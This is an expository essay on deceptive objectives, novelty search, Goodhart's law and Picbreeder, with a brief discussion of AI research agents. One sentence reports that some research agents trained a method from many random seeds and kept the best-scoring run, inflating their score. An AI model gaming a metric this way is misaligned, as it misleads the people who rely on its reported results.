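# Fixed Objectives and Open-Ended Search in Scientific Discovery

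## Objectives, deception and open-ended search: the basic ideas

Open-ended search is a way of looking for inventions, designs or discoveries without a fixed goal as a guide. The more common practice, and the standard one in machine learning, is to set a goal, measure how close each attempt comes to it, and build on the closest attempts. Since 2008, the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, and a research community that formed around this work, have argued that this practice is often self-defeating when the goal is hard. They say that following the measure of closeness can lead a search into dead ends, and that a search that rewards attempts simply for being different sometimes reaches the goal first.

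Laboratories now have to decide whether to give AI research agents, which are language models with tools that plan, run and report research with little supervision, a score to raise or a field to explore. A score can work very well. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine agents built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to work on training a strong language model with supervision only from a weaker one. The score was 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it did as well as it would have with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Wen and colleagues would give well-specified problems like this one to agents and free people to work on vaguer, riskier problems. Whether that division is sensible depends on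 how having a score to raise affects a search.

### Search and its dead ends

Search here means making variants of what already exists, keeping some of them, and varying those again. A search space is the set of all candidates that a search could in principle produce. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) formulates a machine learning research task as this kind of search. The agent receives a starting workspace, an evaluation metric, a baseline score and a time limit. At each step, it picks an earlier experiment as the parent, forms a hypothesis, and edits the parent's code to test it. An evaluator then runs the code and returns a score. The experiments form a tree, and the agent determines which branches grow by choosing the parents.

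An objective is a stated goal together with a measure of how close a candidate comes to it. This measure, written as a function from candidates to numbers, is called the objective function. An objective is a checkable target if anyone can easily and reliably verify whether a candidate attains it, as with a formal proof or a test score.

The search space is like a landscape in which neighbouring points differ by one small change and height is the score. The simplest search, hill climbing, tries a small change and keeps it only if the score goes up. It stops at a local optimum, a point from which every small change lowers the score, even though higher points exist elsewhere.

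Agents trying to raise a score behave in a similar way. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent eight times on one programming-contest task. The runs levelled off at best scores between 68.3 and 100.0, and much more computing did not close the gaps. When the researchers mapped the submitted programs by similarity of approach, each run stayed mostly in one region, which they called an "idea basin". A language model judged the similarity, so the map is only as reliable as those judgements. When the researchers cleared the agents' chat history at intervals but kept their files, the average normalized score over 11 tasks rose from 0.45 to 0.55. This suggests that the agents were stuck partly because of their own accumulated reasoning and not the shape of the problem, so a basin is not quite the same as a local optimum.

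An objective is deceptive when its measure of progress leads the search away from the path that reaches the goal. The standard everyday example, from *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011), is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. The goal is to free the fingers, and the natural measure of progress is the distance between them. Pulling them apart increases that distance slightly but tightens the tube. To loosen it, the fingers must first be pushed together, which makes the measure worse but lets them slide out afterward. A hill climber that rejects every change for the worse never pushes them together.

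The push is a stepping stone, an intermediate result from which a search can reach a later one, whether or not the two look alike. An objective function may not reward stepping stones, or even register them. *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008), an earlier paper by the same pair, gives the example of a simulated two-legged robot that falls over on every early attempt, so a score for walking does not distinguish better leg swings from worse ones. Trainers got round this by first hanging the robot from a string. An uninformative score like this can stall a search just as the misleading score in the finger trap does, but it at least leaves the search free to wander.

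Specialists disagree about how common deception is, partly because they define it differently. David Goldberg's original 1987 definition concerned genetic "building blocks" that fail to combine into the best solution. Lehman and Stanley use a looser definition, under which a problem is deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the objective in a reasonable time. This comes close to counting every failure as deception, including failures caused by too little computing power. In 1995, Terry Jones and Stephanie Forrest proposed a more precise test, which checks whether the score correlates with the true distance to the goal. However, the true distance is known only for problems that have already been solved. Some researchers in the 1990s thought the field overemphasized deception, while Darrell Whitley concluded that the only challenging problems are those with some degree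 of it.

### How an evolutionary algorithm works

Much of the experimental evidence comes from evolutionary algorithms, which imitate breeding. The basic version runs as follows.

1. Create a population of candidates at random. Each has a genome, a coded description from which the program can build the candidate, such as the list of connections in a small neural network.
2. Build and test every candidate. If the candidates are robot controllers, let each one drive the robot for a fixed time, then compute its fitness, the field's word for its score on the objective function.
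3. Select parents, giving fitter candidates more offspring.
4. Produce the offspring by mutation (small random changes to a genome) and often by crossover (splicing the genomes of two parents).
5. Put the offspring in place of some or all of the old population and return to step 2, until a candidate meets the goal or the budget runs out.

Most neural networks learn by backpropagation, which calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the objective function. Neuroevolution instead uses evolution to produce neural networks, and evolution needs only a score for each candidate. *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution* explains that evolution does not need the calculation that backpropagation performs.

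Lehman and Stanley's experiments use a neuroevolution method called NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies). NEAT begins with very small networks, and its mutations can add nodes and connections. It labels each new piece of structure with a historical marking so that crossover can line up corresponding parts of two networks. It also groups networks into species and reduces competition between species, which gives a newly enlarged network time to adjust before it has to compete with established ones. Because the networks start small and grow, simple behaviours tend to appear before complicated ones.

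Different genomes can produce the same behaviour. For example, many different networks will drive a robot into the same wall. An algorithm can therefore compare candidates by what they do instead of how they are built. Novelty search, the method Lehman and Stanley proposed, ignores the objective and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones.

Deception causes harm at step 3. If selection is strict, the descendants of a few early high scorers soon fill the population, and candidates that could have led to a better solution die out while their scores are still poor. Programmers have long had remedies. Fitness sharing makes similar candidates compete with one another, which spreads the population out. Simulated annealing, a method from outside evolutionary computation, accepts some changes that worsen the score. Programmers who know the stepping stones can also supply them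 by hand, as a curriculum of graded tasks. Lehman and Stanley object that such methods are still guided by objective functions, so a sufficiently misleading one will defeat them. That is true, but how much it matters in practice depends on how misleading the objectives people actually use tend to be, which only experiments can show. Lehman and Stanley do not call novelty search a panacea either.

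### Exploration, exploitation and proxies

The tension between refining and looking elsewhere is older than these algorithms, and its classic statement comes from the study of firms. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, classed search, variation, risk taking and play as exploration, and refinement, efficiency and execution as exploitation. An organization that only explores spends its resources on experiments and gains few of the benefits, while one that only exploits settles into a stable but second-rate routine. March's main point was that organizations do not balance the two automatically. Exploitation brings returns sooner and more reliably, so an organization that learns from its results comes to favor it, gets better at what it already does, and finds experiments less and less attractive.

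AI agents can also narrow their search too soon. When Wen and colleagues let their agents choose what to work on, the agents soon converged on a few directions and did worse than agents that were each assigned a different starting direction. In trial runs for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents settled on an approach so early that the researchers told them to spend a minimum amount of time exploring.

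But more exploration is not always better. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents, all using the same language model, on 18 machine learning tasks. A plain hill climber achieved an average normalized improvement of 0.192, almost matching the 0.193 of the best agent, an elaborate tree search. Hill climbing did well on tasks where small changes often helped and stalled where they seldom did. The variety of solutions an agent tried was not significantly associated with its final result. A seventh agent, which climbed until progress stalled and only then branched out, outperformed both the hill climber and the tree search. All the tasks began from a working baseline and allowed 100 steps per run, so the results are better evidence about improving a known method than about reaching a remote goal.

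An objective can also fail because it measures the wrong thing. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what somebody really wants, as exam marks stand in for learning. Goodhart's law, after a remark by the economist Charles Goodhart in 1975, is the warning that goes with proxies, and its usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which this happens:

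- **Regressional:** choosing high scorers also chooses lucky ones. Suppose the measure M equals the true value G plus random noise, with G and the noise independent, normally distributed around zero and equally variable. A candidate that scores 4 then has an expected true value of only 2.
- **Extremal:** very high scores occur under conditions in which the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds.
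- **Causal:** the act of raising the measure breaks its link with the goal, as when a teacher drills pupils in exam technique.
- **Adversarial:** other people, with aims of their own, exploit the measure.

Some of Wen and colleagues' agents trained the same method from many random starting points and kept whichever run happened to score best, a textbook regressional case.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that which form applies depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur.

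Deception and Goodhart's law are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies. Under Goodhart's law, the search seems to succeed because the score rises, and the remedy is a better measure. Under deception, the search visibly fails to reach the goal, even though the goal may be exactly right. A checkable target can therefore be nearly free of the proxy problem and still be very hard to approach. For example, a program that checks formal proofs leaves almost no doubt about whether a proof is valid, but it gives little indication of how close an unfinished attempt is.

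### Open-endedness and its observer

A laboratory that chooses open-ended search over a fixed objective needs some way to tell exploration from aimless activity. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) offer a formal test in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as designs, proofs or game strategies, and an observer uses a model to predict later artifacts from earlier ones. L(t, T) is the observer's expected error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold.

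- **Novelty:** for every t and every later T there is a still later T′ with L(t, T′) > L(t, T). Something harder to predict is always on its way.
- **Learnability:** whenever t < t′ < T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T). Having seen more of the history makes any given artifact easier to predict.

Endless random noise fails, because an observer who has learned its statistics finds nothing further in it.

Both conditions depend on the observer as well as the system. Hughes and colleagues imagine a machine that produces aircraft designs. To a mouse, each design is new, but the mouse learns nothing from them. A student of aerospace engineering finds the designs both new and instructive. An alien with vast aerospace knowledge could understand every design but might find none of them new. The machine is therefore open-ended only for the student. The observer also decides which features of an artifact count by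 choosing how to measure error, and has to fix that choice before seeing the system. Memory matters too, because a reader working through increasingly difficult encyclopedia articles stops learning after forgetting the earlier ones. For a laboratory, the relevant observers are presumably its own researchers, and a stream of results they could no longer follow would stop being open-ended for them, however novel it was.

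A search can have a fixed objective and still be open-ended, as one of Hughes and colleagues' own examples shows. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, trained by playing against itself to win, a goal that is fixed and easy to check. It nonetheless kept producing strategies that surprised expert players and that they could learn from, so it counts as open-ended within the game of Go. It kept finding new strategies because its opponent improved along with it.

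### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who discuss these ideas often run together three claims of very different strength:

1. Some objectives are deceptive.
2. Ambitious objectives usually are.
3. Science should therefore avoid them.

One clear case, such as the finger trap, is enough to show that some objectives are deceptive. Experiments add detail about how badly a deceptive objective hinders a particular search and what helps overcome the problem.

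Lehman and Stanley offer a rule of thumb about how often objectives are deceptive: ambitious ones usually are. The more ambitious the goal, the harder it is to write a good objective function for it, and the more likely the search is to get stuck at a local optimum. This is plausible, since a remote goal has more unknown steps in front of it, but no number of examples can establish it. That would require choosing a set of ambitious goals without regard to how they turned out, and counting how many were reached by people who aimed at them. Neither stories of lucky discovery nor stories of successful planning provide that count, because few people write down the attempts that led nowhere.

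Stanley and Lehman's 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* extends the advice to avoid ambitious objectives from algorithms to institutions. Even if such objectives usually mislead, the alternative might do worse with the same money and time, and there may be less drastic fixes than giving up the objective. Cai and colleagues' remedy for idea basins is one such fix. At intervals, they start four copies of the agent from the current files with an empty chat history, let each work for a while, and continue from whichever scores highest. On 13 tasks with equal computing budgets, this method reached an average normalized score of 0.78, against 0.47 for a single uninterrupted run and 0.54 for the best of four separate runs. The agents got out of their dead ends even though the score still determined which copy continued. However, these tasks had reliable automatic grading, and the runs lasted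 a few days at most. In a research field, a dead end may last a decade, and nobody can run four copies of the community from the same starting point, so we would need evidence about scientists and their institutions to know whether the same holds there.

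## Novelty search: rewarding difference instead of progress

Lehman and Stanley ran the same evolutionary algorithm under two scoring rules to find out how much harm a misleading objective does. The ordinary rule rewarded candidates for coming close to the goal, while novelty search rewarded them for doing something that earlier candidates had not done. Lehman and Stanley kept the population size, mutation rates and other settings the same, so any difference in the results had to come from the scoring.

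### The algorithm

Someone has to decide what counts as behaviour before the search starts. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the robot's position when its time ran out, described by two numbers. The set of features that a search compares is its behaviour space, which here is the floor plan of the maze.

The search then repeats four steps:

1. Build each new candidate, let it run, and record its behaviour.
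2. Find the k candidates whose behaviour is most similar, looking both in the current population and in an archive, which is a stored collection of past candidates. The mean distance to these k neighbours is the new candidate's novelty.
3. If the novelty exceeds a threshold, store the candidate in the archive.
4. Breed the next candidates from those with the highest novelty, using ordinary mutation and crossover.

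The technical name for the score is sparseness, because it is high where few candidates have been:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the new candidate, μ₁ to μₖ are its k nearest neighbours, and dist is the distance between two behaviours. In the maze experiments k was 15, the population was 250, and dist was the squared distance between end points. The program also checks whether each candidate has reached the goal, but it uses the result only to stop the search.

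A small example uses k = 2 and straight-line distance. The goal is at (4, 0), behind a wall, and three earlier robots stopped at (3, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 1). A new robot stops at (3, 0.5), against the wall and 1.12 from the goal. Its nearest neighbours, (3, 0) and (3, 1), are each 0.5 away, so its novelty is 0.5. Another new robot stops at (0, 4), which is 5.66 from the goal. Its nearest neighbours are (3, 1), 4.24 away, and (2, 0), 4.47 away, so its novelty is 4.36. A fitness-based search keeps the robot at the wall, while novelty search keeps the one at (0, 4).

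The reward for stopping in an area shrinks as more robots stop there, so later robots have to end up somewhere else to score well. With (0, 4) in the archive, a robot that stops at (0, 3.5) has neighbours at distances of 0.5 and 3.91 and scores only 2.20. If another robot then stops at (0, 3.7), it scores 0.25.

The score of 4.36 doesn't indicate whether (0, 4) is on the way to the goal or in a useless corner. Lehman and Stanley give two reasons why a search like this need not wander forever. First, walls and physics limit what a robot can do, so an enormous number of networks produce a manageable number of behaviours. Second, with NEAT, the search tends to exhaust simple behaviours before it reaches complicated ones. The archive also discourages the population from drifting back, as a random walk would, to places it has already left.

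Some of the details don't matter much. When the researchers capped the archive at 250 entries and overwrote the oldest, the search did about as well as with an unlimited archive. Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2015), in *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms*, tried many settings on six mazes and found that k = 15 did well with every type of archive. Storing randomly chosen candidates worked better than storing the most novel ones, as most earlier studies had done.

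### Mazes and a walking robot

The maze robot had six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest obstacle and four that showed the rough direction of the goal. Its fitness was a constant minus its final distance from the goal, and finishing within five units counted as a solution. Lehman and Stanley drew two maps with dead ends near the goal. On the hard map, the robot had to travel through areas of much lower fitness to reach the goal. As a control, they ran NEAT with random fitness scores. They ran each method 40 times on each map.

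On the medium map, novelty search and fitness-based search both succeeded in every run, but novelty search took an average of 18,274 evaluations (trials of one network) and fitness-based search took 56,334. Random selection solved the maze in 21 of the 40 runs. On the hard map, novelty search succeeded in 39 of the 40 runs, fitness-based search in 3 (the paper later gives the figure as 4), and random selection in 4. Selecting robots by their distance to the goal therefore worked no better on this map than selecting them at random. The direction sensors still worked, and novelty search showed that the same algorithm could build a network that solved the maze. Fitness-based search failed because it kept the robots that ended closest to the goal, and these rarely led to a solution.

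Other researchers have found the same pattern. In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence*, a 2017 study of a rival method, novelty search took an average of 19,814 evaluations on the medium maze and 28,493 on the hard one, compared with 48,186 and 73,643 for a search guided by the objective. In *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022), novelty search and fitness-based search both solved the medium map in all 50 runs. On two other maps, novelty search succeeded in 23 and 14 of 50 runs, while fitness-based search never did. The advantage over fitness-based search is therefore easy to reproduce, but the success rate of 39 out of 40 depends on the set-up.

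Another method outperformed novelty search in each of these studies. In the 2017 study, surprise search, which rewards candidates for departing from what recent trends would predict, was significantly faster on the two most deceptive mazes. In the 2022 study, Sugar Search, which also spreads candidates out instead of following the objective, solved 24 runs on the map where novelty search solved 14. None of the successful methods rewards closeness to the goal, and there seems to be nothing special about distance to the nearest neighbours, the measure novelty search uses.

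Anyone can draw a maze that suits this argument by putting a dead end beside the goal, so Lehman and Stanley also tried a simulated two-legged robot whose objective was to travel as far as possible in 15 seconds. Its network received only two inputs, which indicated whether each foot was touching the ground. Fitness was the squared distance travelled. For novelty search, behaviour was the position of the robot's centre of mass, sampled once a second, so falling over in a new way scored as highly as walking. Once the search has tried a few ways of falling, though, staying upright is one of the few remaining ways to produce new behaviour.

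Across 50 runs, the robots from novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average and those from fitness-based search 2.88. The best robot from novelty search travelled 13.7 metres, and the best from fitness-based search 6.8. More than 40% of the fitness-based runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps, in which the robot presumably gains distance by lunging. This result is weaker than the one from the hard maze because the distances from novelty search varied a lot from run to run, and the novelty score used the robot's whole path while the fitness score used only where it ended. The researchers argue that a fitness function could not have used the path without favouring a particular style of walking. They also left out the aids that designers of walking robots normally supply, such as enforced symmetry, so the experiment does not show that novelty search beats a well-designed objective.

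### When difference is cheap

Novelty search clearly failed in one experiment in the same paper. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that the robot could drive off into empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs and fitness-based search in 2, a difference that could easily be chance. Outside the maze, a robot can reach a new spot, and so earn a high novelty score, just by setting off at a slightly different angle, without learning anything about getting round walls.

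The researchers describe novelty as a proxy for stepping stones. Inside the closed maze, a robot usually has to get round obstacles to reach somewhere new, so novelty and skill rise together. The proxy fails in the opened maze, where a robot can reach new places without skill. The novelty score keeps rising, but the search gets no closer to the goal. Novelty search can't be deceived by the objective because it never uses it, but its own novelty score can still mislead it.

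Cuccu and Gomez (2011), in *When Novelty Is Not Enough*, similarly criticized the early successes for all coming from problems with a limited number of possible "different" solutions. On a task with a much larger solution space, they found that selecting for novelty alone had no advantage over selecting for fitness. They did find novelty useful for keeping a fitness-based search diverse.

In *Novelty search creates robots with general skills for exploration*, Velez and Clune (2014) answer the objection that novelty search must get lost in a vast space. They argue that although the space of genomes usually has many dimensions, the search takes place in behaviour space, which is usually designed to have few. This is true of the mazes. But someone first has to work out a short description of behaviour that keeps what matters, and critics can fairly ask how much of the problem that person has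 already solved.

### How much the choice of behaviour gives away

Lehman and Stanley ran novelty search on the closed hard maze again, but defined behaviour as the fitness score itself, so that a robot earned a reward for ending at an unusual distance from the goal. This version solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs, whereas fitness-based search had solved it in 3 or 4 with the same information. Rewarding difference instead of progress therefore helped even when the search could use only the objective's own measure. But using the robot's two coordinates instead of that single number raised the successes from 11 to 39, so most of the improvement depended on a good description of behaviour.

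A robot's distance from the goal is a poor description of where it ended up, because all the places on a circle around the goal are the same distance away. A robot that has found the way round the wall can look the same as one stuck in a dead end on the other side. A coarse description does little harm if it still separates distant places. The researchers laid grids over the maze and treated all end points in the same square as identical, which merged neighbouring places but kept distant ones distinct. Only 4 of 960 runs failed to reach the goal within 500,000 evaluations, even though the coarsest grid had just four squares.

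Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, turned this observation into a theory. For each candidate, they consider the probability that its descendants will reach a given fitness after a given number of generations of mutation. A good description of behaviour should distinguish two candidates when these probabilities differ and treat them as the same when the probabilities are similar, because exploring from both would then be a waste.

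One test of this idea used a 100-by-100 grid, where a point starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite one by small random steps. With the point's position as its behaviour, novelty search needed 63,440 evaluations on average. Folding the grid along the diagonal from start to goal, so that each square counted as the same behaviour as its mirror image, which is equally far along the route, reduced the average to 27,427. Folding it along the other diagonal makes a behaviour space of the same size but matches the start with the goal, and only 6 of 70 runs then found the goal within two million evaluations.

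Irrelevant features also did harm. In another version, each candidate consisted of four such points, only one of which mattered. When the description included three of the points, 21 of 70 runs failed, and when it included all four, 29 failed. Kistemaker and Whiteson conclude that finding a good behaviour description may be as hard as solving the original problem, because nobody can calculate the descendants' prospects without already knowing which candidates succeed. They find it ironic that a method meant to work independently of fitness relies on knowledge tied to fitness.

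Still, this knowledge is often easier to get than the knowledge needed to write an objective function. Kistemaker and Whiteson point out that a designer needs to know which features affect success, but not how. For the maze, the designer only needs to know that location matters, whereas writing an objective that is not deceptive would require knowing the route. The description also does not always have to come from a person who understands the task. Gomes and colleagues list later work that builds descriptions automatically from the record of a robot's sensor readings and movements.

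Even specialists can misjudge which description will work. Kistemaker and Whiteson expected a robot's final position to be a better description than eight positions along its path. The final position worked better on the medium maze, made no difference on the hard one, and worked much worse on a star-shaped maze with many narrow corridors. They guess that many different robots got stuck at the same few spots in the star-shaped maze, so their final positions didn't reflect important differences between them.

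### A random search in the right space

A theoretical result helps explain both the successes and the failures. Doncieux and colleagues, in *Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective* (2019), argue that novelty search behaves in the long run like uniform random search in behaviour space. In a maze, this would mean picking spots on the floor with equal probability and sending a robot to each. Nobody can do this directly, because there is no known way to build a network that takes the robot to a chosen spot. Picking networks at random would not spread the robots evenly either, since most random networks leave the robot near the start or against the nearest wall. Novelty search avoids this problem by breeding from the networks that have reached the less-visited regions so far.

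If the model is right, the number of tries needed depends on the size of the target. A uniform search needs 1/p tries on average to hit a target that fills a fraction p of the space. If success requires each of d independent features to fall within a particular tenth of its range, the target fills 10⁻ᵈ of the space, so the search needs about 100 tries with two features and a million with six. This fits both the failures with irrelevant features and the opened maze, where the goal becomes a tiny part of everything the robot can reach. In a similar open maze that Gomes and colleagues built, 99.5% of the reachable space was irrelevant to the task.

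One of Lehman and Stanley's results seems to contradict this. They described behaviour by 200 positions along the robot's path, or 400 numbers, and novelty search still solved the hard maze about as quickly as before. They attribute this to NEAT trying simple networks first. Kistemaker and Whiteson's explanation is that positions along a path are far from independent. In the hard maze, a robot's earlier positions largely determined where it finished, so the extra numbers added few new behaviours. The important quantity is how many different behaviours the candidates can produce, which the number of features can badly overstate.

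Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) argue that novelty search also favours evolvable candidates, those whose offspring behave in varied ways, and that it continues to do so after the population has reached the edges of behaviour space. If so, a run may produce a population that adapts more readily, whereas independent random draws would not.

*Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge* (Wiegand, 2020) disputes the claim that novelty search has no objective. Individual candidates have none, but the archive as a whole is under pressure to cover the space, so that no point is far from a stored candidate, and to do so efficiently, so that no two stored candidates are close together. In simulations of a simplified version in an unbounded five-dimensional space, the archive eventually stopped covering new ground and only filled in gaps. Exactly when this happened is doubtful, because Wiegand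 estimates the archive's spacing from the largest distance between two members, although the definition calls for the smallest. The simulations also compared genomes directly and had no task. Even with these limitations, the general point holds that novelty search replaces a goal for each candidate with a goal for the archive, and can stall while pursuing that goal too.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready show that all search methods that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well when averaged over every possible objective function on a finite search space. A method that outperforms another on some problems must therefore do worse on others. Novelty search has an advantage in a maze where heading toward the goal leads to a dead end, but when a straight corridor leads to the goal, it wastes trials exploring the rest of the maze.

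Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, accept that no general cure for deception can exist, and take this as a reason to look beyond objective-based search. But the no-free-lunch theorems apply equally to novelty search, so they rule out the claim that either method is better in general. They also have little bearing on which method to use for a real problem, because they average over all possible objective functions. Most of these functions are chaotic, giving similar candidates unrelated scores, while mazes, walking robots and most things people want to design are much more orderly.

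### How often novelty search wins

No one can reliably say what percentage of ambitious objectives are deceptive, because researchers usually choose their test problems to show deception. Perhaps the nearest thing to a fair sample is the set of randomly generated mazes in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*. Novelty search outperformed objective-based search on a wide variety of these mazes, and objective-based search became less reliable as the mazes got harder. This supports the rule that ambitious objectives tend to be deceptive, at least for mazes, but it doesn't show how often the rule holds for problems where behaviour is harder to describe.

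On tasks that are not deceptive, novelty search usually matches or does worse than fitness-based search. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) notes that earlier studies had found novelty search unable to match fitness-based search on such tasks. In its own experiment, a group of robots had to gather in one place, and most runs using the fitness function found a good solution. Novelty search reached a comparable final score with a suitable description of behaviour, but a significantly lower one with a poorer description. However, it was ahead for much of the first 40 generations.

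Combining novelty and fitness scores often works better than using either alone. Across their six mazes, Gomes and colleagues found that weighting the two equally led to a solution in significantly more runs than pure novelty search or pure fitness-based search. Giving novelty three quarters of the weight was little better than using novelty alone. The objective was evidently a poor guide on its own in these mazes, but it still contained useful information. This is evidence against the strongest reading of the hard-maze result, that the searcher should discard the objective.

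*Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) treats pure novelty search, which aims to collect novel solutions, as a separate problem from "novelty-augmented optimization", which adds a novelty score to an objective. Pure novelty search is useful when variety is itself the aim. For example, *Novelty-Based Generation of Continuous Landscapes with Diverse Local Optima Networks* (2026) uses it to produce varied test problems for optimization algorithms. Mathematical analysis has also moved towards hybrids. In *Theoretical Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms with Quality Diversity*, Dang et al. (2025) study path planning with a method that looks for the best solution in each region of behaviour space.

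Novelty is also a poor predictor of success in some searches that use language models. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) examined evolutionary searches in which a language model proposes the new candidates. Models that proposed more novel solutions did not achieve better results, while models that frequently made small improvements did. This agrees with what Zou and colleagues found for research agents. Neither study tested searches that select for novelty. There is little reason to expect such selection to help on problems where small improvements lead steadily to better solutions.

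Pure novelty search is therefore best suited to problems that meet three conditions. Following the objective must be little better than selecting at random, it must be practical to run thousands of trials, and there must be a way to describe behaviour so that candidates that do something new are usually also more capable. A closed maze meets all three conditions. Removing two of its walls violated the last one, and the success rate fell from 39 in 40 to 1 in 20.

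## Picbreeder and the argument against ambitious objectives

Novelty search grew out of Picbreeder, a website that opened in August 2007 and let visitors breed pictures much as people breed dogs. Picbreeder as a whole had no goal, unlike the maze experiments, which had one that the search ignored. Stanley, whose laboratory built the site, came to believe that its users found so much because they were not looking for anything in particular.

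### Breeding pictures

A small neural network draws each picture one point at a time. It takes a point's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. The network's nodes compute simple functions that produce regular patterns. For example, applying a sine wave to x makes a pattern repeat, and applying a bell curve, which has the same value at x and −x, makes the left half mirror the right.

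*Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes a site where users bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents. NEAT, the algorithm from the maze experiments, mutated the parents' networks to make new pictures, and the user picked again. Users could publish a picture they liked, and anyone could then continue breeding from it. By August 2010 the site held over 7,500 published pictures, 88.1% of them bred from an earlier one. The average published picture took about 20 generations in its own session, and 151 including the generations of its ancestors.

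Random networks of this kind almost always produce shapeless blobs, yet users found butterflies, cars, planets and, most famously, a skull. The skull took 74 generations to evolve. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a donut and a dish, with no sign that they would lead to a skull. Users picked those pictures because they liked them for their own sake.

### The same algorithm with a target

Could NEAT find such pictures again on purpose? Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, took six images from the site and ran the site's own algorithm 20 times on each, with a formula in place of the human user. The formula compared the brightness of each pixel, and the differences between neighbouring pixels, with those of the target:

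fitness = 1 − E², where E is the average of 1 − e^(−5|c − t|)

Here c is the candidate's value for a feature and t is the target's. Each run had a population of 150 and could last up to 30,000 generations. A run succeeded if its fitness passed 0.75. Woolley and Stanley equate this with an average error of 5.75%, which matches the formula only if the square is removed. As printed, the formula allows an error of about 14% if the error is spread evenly, so the threshold may have been easier to meet than they thought.

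The table sets each original Picbreeder image beside the averages for the runs that succeeded in matching it.

| Target | Original network | Re-evolved network | Generations on Picbreeder | Generations to re-evolve | Successful runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 6 functions, 5 connections | 19.5 functions, 23.4 connections | 1 | 3,774 | 14 |
| Crescent | 7 functions, 7 connections | 20.3 functions, 26.4 connections | 12 | 3,500 | 11 |
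| Eye | 10 functions, 16 connections | 18 functions, 24 connections | 12 | 4,840 | 1 |
| Warp | 9 functions, 12 connections | none | 5 | never matched | 0 |
| Butterfly | 25 functions, 75 connections | none | 90 | never matched | 0 |
| Skull | 23 functions, 57 connections | none | 74 | never matched | 0 |

Even the successful runs produced bloated networks. Woolley and Stanley explain that the formula rewards any small patch that increases the resemblance, so the network accumulates structure patch by patch with no overall plan. They argue that a better image-matching formula would do worse, because it would penalize a donut more heavily for not being a skull. The formula did work on an easier task. When runs were given the correct wiring for the simplest image, 19 of 20 found suitable connection strengths.

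Lack of computing power does not explain the failures. A failed run examined about 4.5 million pictures, while the skull's direct ancestry needed only 74 generations of 15 pictures, or 1,110. That count leaves out every path that did not lead to the skull, so a fairer comparison uses the site's total of about 140,000 generations, or 2.1 million pictures. This is still less than half of one failed run, and users thought thousands of those pictures worth publishing.

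But the experiment introduced a target and, at the same time, replaced human judgment with a formula that compares pixels. A person trying to breed a skull might recognize a promising head shape that the formula would score poorly. Woolley and Stanley say that users who arrive with a particular image in mind often get frustrated, and that re-breeding the skull by hand is virtually impossible, but they give no counts. They also did not run novelty search or random selection on the same images, the kind of comparison that made the maze results persuasive.

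### The same picture from a different network

Gradient descent, the standard way of training networks by backpropagation, can reproduce the skull exactly. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) rearranged the skull's network into standard layers, replaced its connection strengths with random ones, and trained it for 100,000 steps to reproduce the picture. The copy looked identical to the original. The method relied on a layout taken from the finished skull, and three attempts with the original, sparser wiring all got stuck. Still, gradient descent reached an objective that NEAT missed in all 20 runs, so the target alone cannot explain NEAT's failures.

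The two networks had little in common internally. Each node's output can be drawn as an image, so the researchers could see how each network built the skull. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and different nodes handle the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. Changing a single connection can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, symmetry appears only in the final layer, and changing one connection distorts the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call this disorder a "fractured entangled representation" and its opposite a "unified factored representation". They found the same contrast in networks that produce images of a butterfly and an apple.

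They trace the difference partly to the order of discovery. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between generations 20 and 36, before any picture resembled a skull, and later pictures inherited it. Gradient descent was trained directly on the finished image, without a simpler symmetrical picture to build on.

It is unclear how much of this is due to the objective. Kumar and colleagues do not claim that Picbreeder's search is superior to ordinary training, and their two networks differ in more than whether there was a target. NEAT started with a few connections and added more, while gradient descent started with all of them at random strengths. The best evidence against the objective itself is the bloat that Woolley and Stanley found, since they used NEAT throughout, but it comes only from the three easiest images.

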